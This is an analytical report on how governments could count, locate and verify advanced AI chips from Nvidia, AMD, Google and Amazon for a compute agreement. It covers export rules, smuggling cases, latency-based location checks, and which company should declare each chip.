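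US law does not require Nvidia to know much about what happens after a resale. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a diversion only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it. BIS adds two requirements, which Avellar and Grunewald explain. A company that sees a red flag, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, must inquire. It also may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips. Foreign resellers are liable too, since US export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment and usually an extradition.

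The present rules require sellers to avoid suspicious sales. Nvidia can sell a server board to a distributor, find nothing suspicious, and never learn who owns it two years later. A chain of custody would require sellers to report ordinary sales as well.

Some of the necessary records already exist. Exporters file shipment details with the US government before the goods leave, and license applications list quantities and end users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these files show how many chips a company has received over time, which can differ from how many it still has. Reporting by the holder is already required on a small scale. Foreign data centers with a special authorization, known as Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

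### The Super Micro case

In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men had already shipped the servers to China when inspectors came to look for the servers. The men allegedly set up non-working replicas in repackaged boxes with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during the inspection.

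These are allegations, but the method is simple enough that anyone drafting an agreement should assume others will try it. An inspector with a correct list of serial numbers from Nvidia could have ticked off every one, because the stickers would have matched the list.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet against names submitted in advance, look for tampered labels, and test whether the equipment runs. Attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key built into it, is a stronger check than a label. It also gives the designer a role that a packaging plant's tally cannot replace, because inspectors need reference data to check the keys. Nvidia is the natural source of that data for its own chips.

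Inspectors could also make the owner bring the chip to them. Avellar and Grunewald discuss random return requests, under which an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The owner would struggle to deliver it on time if it was secretly in another country. Data centers already remove chips routinely. In one study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of failures. An agreement between the United States and China would need a collection point other than an American embassy, and owners could still try to hand in replicas.

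### Who owns the chips already sold

Inspectors would have existing ownership data to start from. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) breaks down the world's stock of leading AI chips by owner. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on Epoch AI's data for their figure of 15.7 million chips traced to an owner, out of 20.2 million. They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it measures computing power rather than the number of physical chips inspectors would have to find.

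About 78% of that computing power has a named owner. The five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google has around a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together hold 5 to 6%, and Epoch AI does not break this down by company. The remaining 3.4 million H100-equivalents, about 17%, belong to "other" owners and are mostly Nvidia hardware.

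Epoch AI estimated each hyperscaler's purchases from financial data, without tracking chips to specific buildings. It took the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue, divided it using analysts' estimates, and checked the results against what the companies spend on equipment and buildings. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. Figures for a single company can differ widely. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, but late in the year the research firm Omdia estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it had carried out its plan, so outsiders cannot tell whether Omdia's estimate was too low or Meta bought fewer than planned.

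Most of the "other" owners are probably not hiding. Epoch AI expects the most important to be neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing power. CoreWeave, the largest, has 850 megawatts of data center capacity, and there are dozens more. Ordinary companies, research laboratories and government-backed projects make up much of the rest. Investigators might account for a good part of the "other" chips by writing to each neocloud. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

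Grunewald and Fist, two researchers whom Epoch AI cites, estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Nvidia booked the revenue from those chips, so its worldwide total would still be right, but the national totals would show too many chips in whatever country the first buyer named and too few in China. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its main figure for China and estimates them separately. If an agreement set limits by country, these errors would matter more than a small error in the global count, and Nvidia's sales records could not correct them.

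### Checking location by signal delay

In 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. Late that year it announced optional software that data center owners can install to monitor their Nvidia chips, including the chips' locations. Nvidia stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware and no "kill switch" to turn them off remotely. This matters to foreign customers who worry about American control.

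The location check measures how long a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, which answers with its cryptographic key. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over ordinary fiber. A chip just across the border in Malaysia would be much harder to tell from one in Singapore.

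Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. Nvidia's own system will measure delays to servers that Nvidia runs, and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. That would be a small expense for Nvidia, which takes in $12.5 million of revenue about every 14 minutes at its latest quarterly rate.

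A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because its owner can send the signal on a detour and congestion can also delay it. Making a chip seem nearer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone with private high-speed lines could do it if the system assumes that signals travel over the slower public internet. An attacker who took over a landmark could invent the delays. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a registry of where each chip should be, since the measurements can't be checked without one.

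The check also works only on a chip that is switched on and connected. Inspectors get no response from a chip in a crate, or from one in a data center that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. A missing response may therefore have an innocent explanation or be a sign of a violation. As long as the software is optional, a response may also be missing because the owner never installed it, and smugglers are unlikely to install it by choice.

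Congress may make location verification mandatory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would make the Commerce Department require it on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The bill does not prescribe the delay method. It would also leave out chips that stay in American data centers, which probably hold most of US companies' computing power. China would notice that gap, and would be unlikely to accept evidence from servers that Nvidia controls. A treaty version would need landmark servers that both sides could inspect.

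### AMD's mixed accounts

AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in merchant chips. In the last quarter of 2025, it shipped 226,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. AMD's shipments were about 5% of the total for the designers in the ranking.

AMD's reported data center revenue includes both Instinct GPUs, its AI chips, and EPYC processors, its general-purpose server chips. AMD does not separate the two for most quarters, so outsiders have to estimate Instinct revenue. Epoch AI bases its estimates on two disclosures. Instinct brought in more than $5 billion of the $12.6 billion in data center revenue in 2024, and the main Instinct product first passed $1 billion a quarter in the spring of that year. Epoch AI fills in the other quarters using product launches and executives' comments.

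For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of Instinct revenue run from about $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion, out of data center revenue of $4.34 billion. AMD had just launched its MI350 series, at an estimated $22,000 to $30,000 per chip. If every Instinct chip it sold had belonged to that series, the extremes would be

$1.5 billion ÷ $30,000 = 50,000 and $2.4 billion ÷ $22,000 ≈ 109,000.

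The higher figure is more than twice the lower. The real uncertainty is greater, because AMD was also selling older chips that cost much less. Prices also vary by customer. Microsoft reportedly paid around $10,000 for an earlier model, the MI300X, while others paid up to $15,000.

AMD itself knows how many Instinct chips it has shipped and could declare them as easily as Nvidia could, but its declaration would be harder to check. Inspectors could at least compare Nvidia's declared units with its published computing revenue. For AMD, they would first have to ask how revenue divides between processors and GPUs, so a compute agreement should require that breakdown from every designer whose accounts combine the two.

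Public information occasionally shows how many chips a single buyer received. The US government supercomputer El Capitan, for example, contains about 44,500 of AMD's MI300A chips, most of which AMD delivered in the second and third quarters of 2024. There is much less public evidence about AMD's commercial customers. Epoch AI relies mainly on 2024 estimates that most Instinct GPUs went to Meta and Microsoft, and it extends these to 2025 with more uncertainty.

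AMD's contracts with OpenAI and Meta could improve on that. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with GPUs that will draw up to six gigawatts of power, and in February 2026 it announced an agreement of the same size with Meta. Each customer also received a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price. The warrants vest in stages, the first with the initial gigawatt and the others as purchases grow toward six.

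At each stage AMD and OpenAI must agree that the milestone has been met, and their interests are partly opposed. OpenAI receives shares when a delivery counts, so it has a reason to report every chip. Those shares reduce the stake of AMD's existing shareholders, which gives AMD a reason not to count chips it never delivered. Auditors and securities regulators will care whether each milestone was met, because the warrants could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Few other chip sales will produce a record that two companies and their auditors have such strong reasons to get right.

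The record is in gigawatts, which a chip registry would have to convert into numbers of chips. If a GPU and its share of the servers, networking and cooling draw two kilowatts, a gigawatt supports 500,000 GPUs. At three kilowatts, it supports about 333,000. Either figure would be several times the number of AI chips that AMD seems to have sold in the third quarter of 2025, so these two customers could soon account for most of its output. The contracts must define how a gigawatt is measured, and inspectors would need to see that definition and each model's power rating.

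Vesting also depends on AMD's share price, so a tranche can stay unvested after AMD has delivered every chip if the price is below the target. An outsider who watched only the warrants would then conclude that the project was late. The milestones are also far apart, and AMD could deliver hundreds of thousands of GPUs between the first gigawatt and the next vesting milestone without any public sign.

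A milestone also would not establish who owns the chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owns very little of the computing power it uses and gets most of it from cloud companies. If a cloud company buys AMD's GPUs and runs them for OpenAI, the warrant record would point to OpenAI even though the cloud company owned the hardware. Inspectors would need the delivery documents behind each milestone, showing the chip model, the number of packages and the data center's address. AMD and its customers have to keep some of these documents to run their contracts, and a compute agreement could require them all to submit copies.

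## Google's TPU, designed for its own use and now sold

Nvidia's and AMD's accounts start from chip sales, but Google sold no TPUs for most of their history. It began using them in its own data centers in 2015, and for years other companies could only rent time on them through Google's cloud, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*. Google still does not publish how many TPUs it has. The best public evidence is dollar figures from Broadcom, which supplies the chips.

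Google owns the TPU's architecture and software. Broadcom does the physical design and supplies circuits for moving data and managing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Broadcom also orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Each company therefore has a different part of the record: TSMC knows how many wafers it processed for Broadcom, Broadcom knows how many working TPUs it delivered and to whom, and Google knows what each version can do and where it has installed the ones it bought.

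### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Epoch AI estimates what Google paid Broadcom in a year and divides it by an estimated price per chip. For 2025 it starts with Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue, which was almost exactly $20 billion. Part of that came from networking chips. Broadcom's executives said that custom accelerators made up 65% in the third quarter, and Epoch AI assumes a similar share for the whole year:

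$20 billion × 0.65 = $13 billion.

Separating Google from Broadcom's other customers was fairly easy for 2024, when the only other large buyer of Broadcom's custom accelerators was Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year, which left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

For 2025, Epoch AI relies on rougher evidence. Google's capital spending rose by about 75%, and if its payments to Broadcom rose as fast, they reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Estimates that Google accounted for about 90% of Broadcom's custom accelerator revenue imply payments of a little under $12 billion. Other analysts' models range from $11 billion to $13 billion. The close agreement among these figures is limited evidence that they are right, because capital spending also pays for buildings and Nvidia GPUs, and the analysts presumably work from the same statements by Broadcom.

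Google does not publish the price it pays for a TPU either, so Epoch AI builds one up from the parts. It adds the cost of the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's packaging, and the circuit board and power hardware. Then it adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom's gross margin is 60%, a chip that costs it $1,000 to produce sells for

$1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500.

For the v7, which Google calls Ironwood, the estimated production cost is $4,600 to $5,500 and the median estimate of Google's price is $12,000. For the cheaper v6e the median price is $4,100. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on one version, it would have received

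$12 billion ÷ $4,100 ≈ 2.9 million v6e chips

or

$12 billion ÷ $12,000 = 1 million v7 chips.

So the same payment is consistent with chip counts that differ by a factor of almost three, though the difference in computing power is much smaller. According to Google's published specifications, a v6e has about 93% of an H100's peak 8-bit performance, and a v5p, an older training chip, has about 46%.

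| If all $12 billion went on | Median price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

An inspector estimating the number of packages would mainly need to know how Google divided its spending between the v6e and the v7. For total computing power, the amount spent on the v5p would matter more, because the v5p delivers about a third as much computing power per dollar as the v6e.

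Google bought v5p, v6e and v7 TPUs in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the v6e was in full production throughout the year, that v5p output stayed roughly constant, and that v7 production started in the second half. If half the money went on the v6e and a quarter on each of the others, Google would have received about 2.2 million chips, with the computing power of about 2.2 million H100s. That split is only an illustration. Google has said little about the real one, and Epoch AI's estimate of it relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts.

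### How far the estimate could be off

Uncertainty about Broadcom's margin could change the estimated number of chips by hundreds of thousands. In early 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the custom chip business could earn margins similar to the company's overall gross margin, then about 75%. During 2025 Broadcom said the margins were lower than that. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and in 2026 Tan disputed a suggestion of 45 to 50%. Epoch AI uses a range of 50 to 65%. If a v7 costs Broadcom $5,000 to produce, Google pays $10,000 per chip at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so $12 billion buys 1.2 million chips at the lower margin and 840,000 at the higher one.

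Outside price estimates differ too. One research firm put the v7 at $8,000, which would make the answer 1.5 million. Another analyst estimated $13,000, and the news outlet The Information reported $12,000. Google may have negotiated terms that none of these estimates reflect.

Broadcom's 2025 financial year ended on November 2, so its revenue for the year leaves out the last two months of the calendar year, when TPU v7 production was growing. Epoch AI's figures adjust for this by interpolating between quarters. They also include chips that Broadcom had made but Google had not yet installed.

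Epoch AI handles the known uncertainties by running the calculation many times with different inputs and reporting a 90% interval. This interval cannot account for a supplier missing from the model. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Google was preparing to work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, on a later TPU. Any TPUs that Google gets through MediaTek would add nothing to Broadcom's revenue, so an outsider using Epoch AI's method would miss them.

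The method's margin of error will also grow with Broadcom's revenue. In 2025, a mistake of five percentage points in the share of custom accelerators would have been worth $1 billion, or about 83,000 v7 chips. Broadcom projects AI semiconductor revenue of about $115 billion for its 2027 financial year, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. The same mistake would then be worth $5.75 billion, or about 480,000 chips at the v7's price. Google has given outsiders nothing for the TPU comparable to Jensen Huang's two rough totals for Nvidia, against which they could at least test their models.

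### How Google's chip reached other companies

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs through Google Cloud, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. This appeared to be a larger version of the old arrangement, in which Google keeps the chips and rents them out. Anthropic then ordered TPUs through Broadcom as well. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, confirmed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of Ironwood TPU racks, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom*.

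Dividing $21 billion by Epoch AI's price of $12,000 per chip gives 1.75 million chips, but that is too high because a rack also contains networking and other equipment that the price leaves out. Adding the chips in the racks to the million in the cloud deal could count some chips twice, since both deals were for Anthropic over roughly the same period.

Broadcom's role was clearer in the next deal. In a securities filing in April 2026, Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity "through Broadcom" from 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes the filing, in which Broadcom warned that Anthropic's use of the capacity depends on its continued commercial success. Broadcom also disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPUs for Google, and a separate one to supply networking and other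 components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. Anthropic confirmed the deal, called it its largest computing commitment so far, and said the vast majority of the new capacity would be in the United States.

The filing contained no dollar amounts or chip counts. The October 2025 deal covered up to a million TPUs and a little over a gigawatt of capacity, or roughly one kilowatt per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts would run 3.5 million TPUs. If the next generation needs 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the same capacity would run about 2.3 million. A regulator could use the gigawatt figure to plan inspections but would need the delivery records to count chips.

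Anthropic's preparations to list its shares have since made more of the contracts public. It has committed $161.2 billion to five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom, according to Parekh. KSL put the commitment at $125.2 billion at the start of October, so either Anthropic added leases during the month or the two figures cover different things. Anthropic also owes Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Parekh notes that Anthropic does not disclose how much of its Google Cloud spending is for TPUs.

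None of these sums converts reliably into a number of chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. They give the interest rate on Broadcom's loan to two decimal places, but Anthropic has blacked out the price of each pod, a large group of linked TPUs. US rules let a company leave out contract terms that it treats as confidential and not material to investors. An agency overseeing a compute agreement would want the unredacted contracts. Broadcom and Anthropic already have these, so reporting would not require them to create a new record.

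Adding up the loans, leases and purchases would be an even worse way to count TPUs than dividing the leases by a price, because it would count many TPUs two or three times. Broadcom's $42 billion loan exists only to cover rent that Anthropic owes under an equipment lease, so the loan and the rent pay for the same hardware. In late October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone lined up another $63 billion to buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking gear for Anthropic (KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*).

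Google itself now sells TPU systems. Its parent company, Alphabet, said these sales contributed meaningfully to the growth of its cloud business in the third quarter of 2026, when cloud revenue reached $30.7 billion, but did not give a figure for them. The published total therefore combines rental income with hardware sales, much as AMD reports its GPUs and server processors together.

Oracle (2026) announced on October 27 that it would offer TPUs on its cloud. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) reports that installation should start in 2027 and expand over several years, and that the companies have not disclosed the capacity or the price. According to reporting by The Information that Parekh cites, Oracle is buying the chips and will use them to serve large customers it shares with Google.

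The evidence that OpenAI will buy TPUs is weaker. The claim comes from The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips*, which relies on one unnamed person and gives no financial terms. Reuters repeated the story but credited it to The Information, so its report is not separate confirmation. OpenAI and Google declined to comment, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026). Parekh found some supporting evidence in a job advertisement for an engineer to lead work on optimizing OpenAI's most advanced models for TPUs. OpenAI probably intends to use many more TPUs, but this evidence is too weak to justify entering a purchase in a ledger.

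Parekh also counts Meta among the TPU's customers and mentions that Fluidstack, a neocloud, runs TPUs in its own data centers. One analyst forecast in July 2026 that Google could build more AI accelerators in 2028 than Nvidia sells, which might push Google to use Intel's factories as well as TSMC's (Shilov, 2026, in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*). An agreement negotiated now would have to work if that forecast came true.

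These sales also make Google's payments to Broadcom a less reliable guide to how many TPUs exist. The payments were a fair guide in 2025, when almost every TPU went to Google. But the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would take in $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, and Reuters reports that Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. An estimate based only on Google's payments would miss a very large number of TPUs.

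### Who owns the TPUs that Anthropic uses

Anthropic leases many of its TPUs, although headlines often describe it as buying them. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a $35 billion debt financing for a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single transaction. The vehicle buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Atlas SP Partners, a unit of Apollo, contributed $800 million and is in effect the vehicle's owner, according to Dong's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. The legal owner of one of the world's largest collections of AI chips is therefore a company that neither designs chips nor trains models.

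Broadcom still has a financial stake in the TPUs after selling them. If Anthropic stops paying rent, the vehicle can sell the chips to repay its lenders, and Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall for the senior lenders. A chip registry would have to track the TPUs through that sale, possibly to several buyers at once, when Anthropic would have little reason to help. The lenders would have a strong reason to know where the chips were, since the chips are their security, so their records could be a useful check on Anthropic's.

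Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* had to piece together the vehicle's debt from the filings of four other companies. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the financing closed, reported that the chips would go to data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. An inspector who asked Google where these TPUs were might get no answer, because Google may never have held them.

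Dong reports that Broadcom and its investors want to put more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity in place by 2028 and that Tan called this deal the first batch. The arrangement could become common, so an agreement should not treat it as an exception.

### Choosing one reporter for each chip

A TPU in one of those four states has a designer (Google), a company that ordered it from the factory (Broadcom), an owner (the vehicle) and a user (Anthropic). Any of them could plausibly be the one to declare it. If several do, an agency that adds up their declarations will get a total that is too high. If each assumes that another company will declare the chip, it will be missing from the total.

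The agreement could require the designer to report every chip made to its design, whoever sells or owns it. It could instead assign the duty to the company that places the factory order, or to the seller of record, the company named as seller on the invoice.

Suppose that Broadcom orders three million v7 chips in a year and all of them work. It sells 1.6 million to Google for Google's own data centers. It sells another 400,000 to Google, which sells them on to a cloud company such as Oracle. A financing vehicle buys 600,000 and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom keeps the remaining 400,000 and leases them to Anthropic itself. (The numbers are invented, but Rijo describes an equipment lease under which an Anthropic subsidiary pays Broadcom.)

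| Where the chips go | Actual number | Designer reports | Company placing the order reports | Sellers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own data centers | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Google, then a cloud company | 0.4 million | 0.4 million | 0.4 million | 0.8 million |
| Financing vehicle, leased to Anthropic | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
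| Broadcom, leased to Anthropic | 0.4 million | 0.4 million | 0.4 million | none |
| Total | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |

Under the seller rule, the agency counts the resold chips twice, because Broadcom and Google each have an invoice for them. It does not count the chips that Broadcom leases out, because nobody has sold them. In this example the two mistakes cancel, so the total would match TSMC's records even though 400,000 chips, with the computing power of about 920,000 H100s, were missing from the ledger.

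The agreement could fix both problems by counting only the first sale of each chip and treating a lease as a sale, but it would then need another clause for companies that never sell or lease their chips. The seller rule's one advantage is that invoices identify the buyer and auditors already check the revenue, so sales records are good for tracing chips and for checking a count that someone else has supplied.

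It would be simpler to require reports from Broadcom, since it places the orders. Its figures should match TSMC's with no adjustment for resales, and it would know about an order months before the chips existed. Broadcom would have to report by model and by designer, since it also orders chips for other customers.

This rule works less well once Google has more than one supplier. If MediaTek ordered some TPUs, two companies would each report part of the same program. MediaTek is in Taiwan, so including it in an agreement between governments would raise the same difficulty as including TSMC. If Google began ordering some versions from a factory itself, Google would have to report those. Companies that wanted to make their output harder to follow could easily change who placed the order.

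Belfield's list of companies for an international registry omits Broadcom. If the companies on that list had to declare the chips they ordered, Alphabet could truthfully leave out every TPU that Broadcom had ordered for it. Those TPUs would appear only in TSMC's records, under Broadcom's name.

Under a designer rule, Google would report all TPUs, whether Broadcom or MediaTek ordered them and whether TSMC or Intel made them. It could do so through the US government. The main objection is that Google may not have all the numbers. In the example, a million of the three million TPUs go from Broadcom to Anthropic without Google buying them. Google has a commercial interest in knowing how many copies of its design Broadcom supplies to others, and its contracts may already entitle it to the figure. An agreement should not depend on that, so it should require Broadcom to tell Google at least once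 a quarter how many packages of each model it delivers.

The form would also have to cover every package of Google's design that anyone had received from a supplier. If Google had to report only how many TPUs it had bought, it could honestly answer two million, which would be the wrong total.

The agreement also needs to define "designer", because Parekh describes Broadcom as designing TPUs jointly with Google. Broadcom does a large part of the engineering, and two joint designers could both declare the same chips or each leave them to the other. The simplest test is who owns the architecture, which for the TPU is Google. An annex to the agreement could name one responsible company for every chip model, and a new model would have to be listed there before a factory could start making it.

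The designer rule is the best of the three for counting TPUs, provided that Broadcom also sends the agency its own figures. The agency would compare these with Google's figures, not add them to the total. If Google declared 2.7 million chips of one model and Broadcom reported delivering three million, the agency could request Broadcom's delivery list for that model. It could then compare serial numbers on Google's and Broadcom's lists to find the 300,000 chips missing from Google's declaration. With totals alone, it could only ask the companies to explain the difference.

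Neither list would be enough to find every chip afterwards. Google can name the buildings that hold its own TPUs. But for a TPU that Anthropic leases in Louisiana, the agency would have to get the address from either Anthropic or the vehicle that owns the chip, and require that same party to report when the chip moved.

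## Amazon's Trainium, counted by its owner

Amazon can report the location of almost every Trainium chip, because it designs the chips, owns them and runs the data centers that house them. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs leads the design, with help from the outside firms Marvell and Alchip. Amazon intended Trainium for training AI models and an older line, Inferentia, for running them (inference), but Trainium2, launched in late 2024, does both. Customers rent the chips through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Anthropic is the largest user. Amazon says Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million Trainium2 chips.

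The program also allows a rare test of outside estimates, because Amazon published a count of its Trainium2 chips a month after Epoch AI published an estimate.

### An estimate of 2.5 million and a count of 1.4 million

In early January 2026 Epoch AI put the total number of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million. On February 5 Amazon (2026) wrote in its quarterly results that "Trainium2 is fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". If Amazon's figure is right, the estimate was about 1.8 times the true number. The difference of 1.1 million chips has the computing power of roughly 730,000 H100s, more than three times what AMD shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

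The estimate started from two campuses, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Both are part of Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Using satellite data and Amazon's own statements, Epoch AI estimated that about a million Trainium2 chips were online there at the end of 2025. To estimate the world total, Epoch AI had to assume what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at these campuses and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used.

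A later version of the model shows how this works. It puts 714,000 chips in New Carlisle (with a range of 500,000 to 1 million) and 320,000 in Madison (190,000 to 540,000). It assumes that the two campuses hold 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic uses 60 to 90% of all of them. At the middle of both ranges, the campuses hold 0.775 × 0.75, or about 58%, of the total, which gives

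1,034,000 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 1.8 million.

Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with inputs from across the ranges and got a median of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Its documentation lists the inputs for this later model but not for the January one, so the exact source of the January error is uncertain. Changing the later model's inputs shows that an error of that size can easily arise.

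| Chips in New Carlisle | Chips in Madison | Campuses' share of all Trainium2 | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 714,000 | 320,000 | 58% (middle of both ranges) | 1.8 million |
| 714,000 | 320,000 | 42% (bottom of both) | 2.5 million |
| 714,000 | 320,000 | 77% (top of both) | 1.35 million |
| 1,000,000 | 320,000 | 58% | 2.3 million |
| 500,000 | 320,000 | 58% | 1.4 million |

The calculation would give Amazon's total if the campuses held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips instead of 58%, or if New Carlisle had only 500,000 chips. The February release somewhat supports the second explanation, because it describes Project Rainier as a cluster of "500,000+" chips, and Amazon often uses that name for New Carlisle alone. But "500,000+" could also mean 700,000.

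The evidence for the shares was thin. The upper limit of 85% comes from SemiAnalysis's estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before most of the two campuses opened, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI calls its figure for Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips a "rough guess". It points out that Trainium2 revenue grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after the campuses began to come online. That means 60% of the quarter's revenue was new. But revenue also rises when customers start using chips that were already installed, so the growth is weak evidence about where the chips were.

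Dividing by an uncertain share also stretches the range upward. Lowering the campuses' share from 58% to 42% adds almost 700,000 chips to the total, while raising it to 77% removes only about 430,000. The total falls to 1.4 million only if one input is near the end of its range or several are wrong in the same direction. If the model's probabilities decrease smoothly below the median, its probability for a total of 1.4 million or less was about 10%.

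Satellite images give little indication of which chips an AWS data center contains. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* describes the Trainium buildings as identical in design to the ordinary cloud data centers AWS was building five years earlier.

Morgan Stanley's older, packaging-based forecast from February 2025 was more accurate. It included 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. With about 300,000 chips from 2024, the total is 1.4 million, and Epoch AI calls the forecast "quite consistent" with Amazon's count. One accurate forecast is weak evidence, but it is a reason to check Amazon's declarations against packaging records first and satellite images second.

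An inspectorate that trusted the January estimate would have accused Amazon of hiding 1.1 million chips. With the later range, it could have missed real underreporting, because a company with 2.6 million chips could have declared 1.4 million and still been within the range.

### What "landed" means

Amazon's sentence is much better evidence than the model, but it can be read in at least three ways. "Landed" could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were running. Epoch AI thinks "fully subscribed" suggests they were running, since it means customers had taken all the capacity. By Epoch AI's rough timeline, Amazon received 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025. If chips take three months to install, around 325,000 could have been delivered but not yet in use at the end of the year.

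The date is also unclear. The release covers results through December 31, but the sentence about Trainium2 is in a list of highlights outside the quarterly figures, so it probably describes the situation on February 5. At the pace of late 2025, about 130,000 chips would have arrived in the five weeks between those dates.

The release gives the number as 1.4 million chips, while Amazon said "over 1.4M" on the earnings call. Epoch AI takes this to mean less than 1.5 million, because Amazon would presumably have said 1.5 million if it had that many. It still uses 1.4 million as its best estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests a margin of error of about 10%. That margin is good for a research database, but in a declaration it would amount to 140,000 chips.

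Amazon has also kept changing what it counts.

| Date | Amazon's figure | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 1 million "in production" | Trainium2 |
| February 2026 | 1.4 million "landed" | Trainium2 |
| April 2026 | Over 2.1 million "landed" in 12 months | All AI chips, more than half of them Trainium |
| October 2026 | One installed about every 14 seconds | AI chips, type not stated |

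The December figure comes from chief executive Andy Jassy, as reported in Benzinga's *Amazon's AI Chip Trainium2 Hits Multi-Billion Dollar Revenue Run Rate* (2025). "In production" could mean that a factory was making the chips or that customers were using them.

The February figure is a running total for one model, so it cannot be subtracted from the April figure in Amazon (2026), which covers a year's intake of every model, including Nvidia's. More than half of the 2.1 million chips in the April figure were Trainium, so at least 1.05 million Trainium chips arrived between April 2025 and March 2026. Epoch AI's timeline suggests that about 880,000 of those had arrived by December, which leaves a rough minimum of 170,000 for the first three months of 2026. The actual number could be several hundred thousand higher, and the figures don't separate Trainium2 from its successor.

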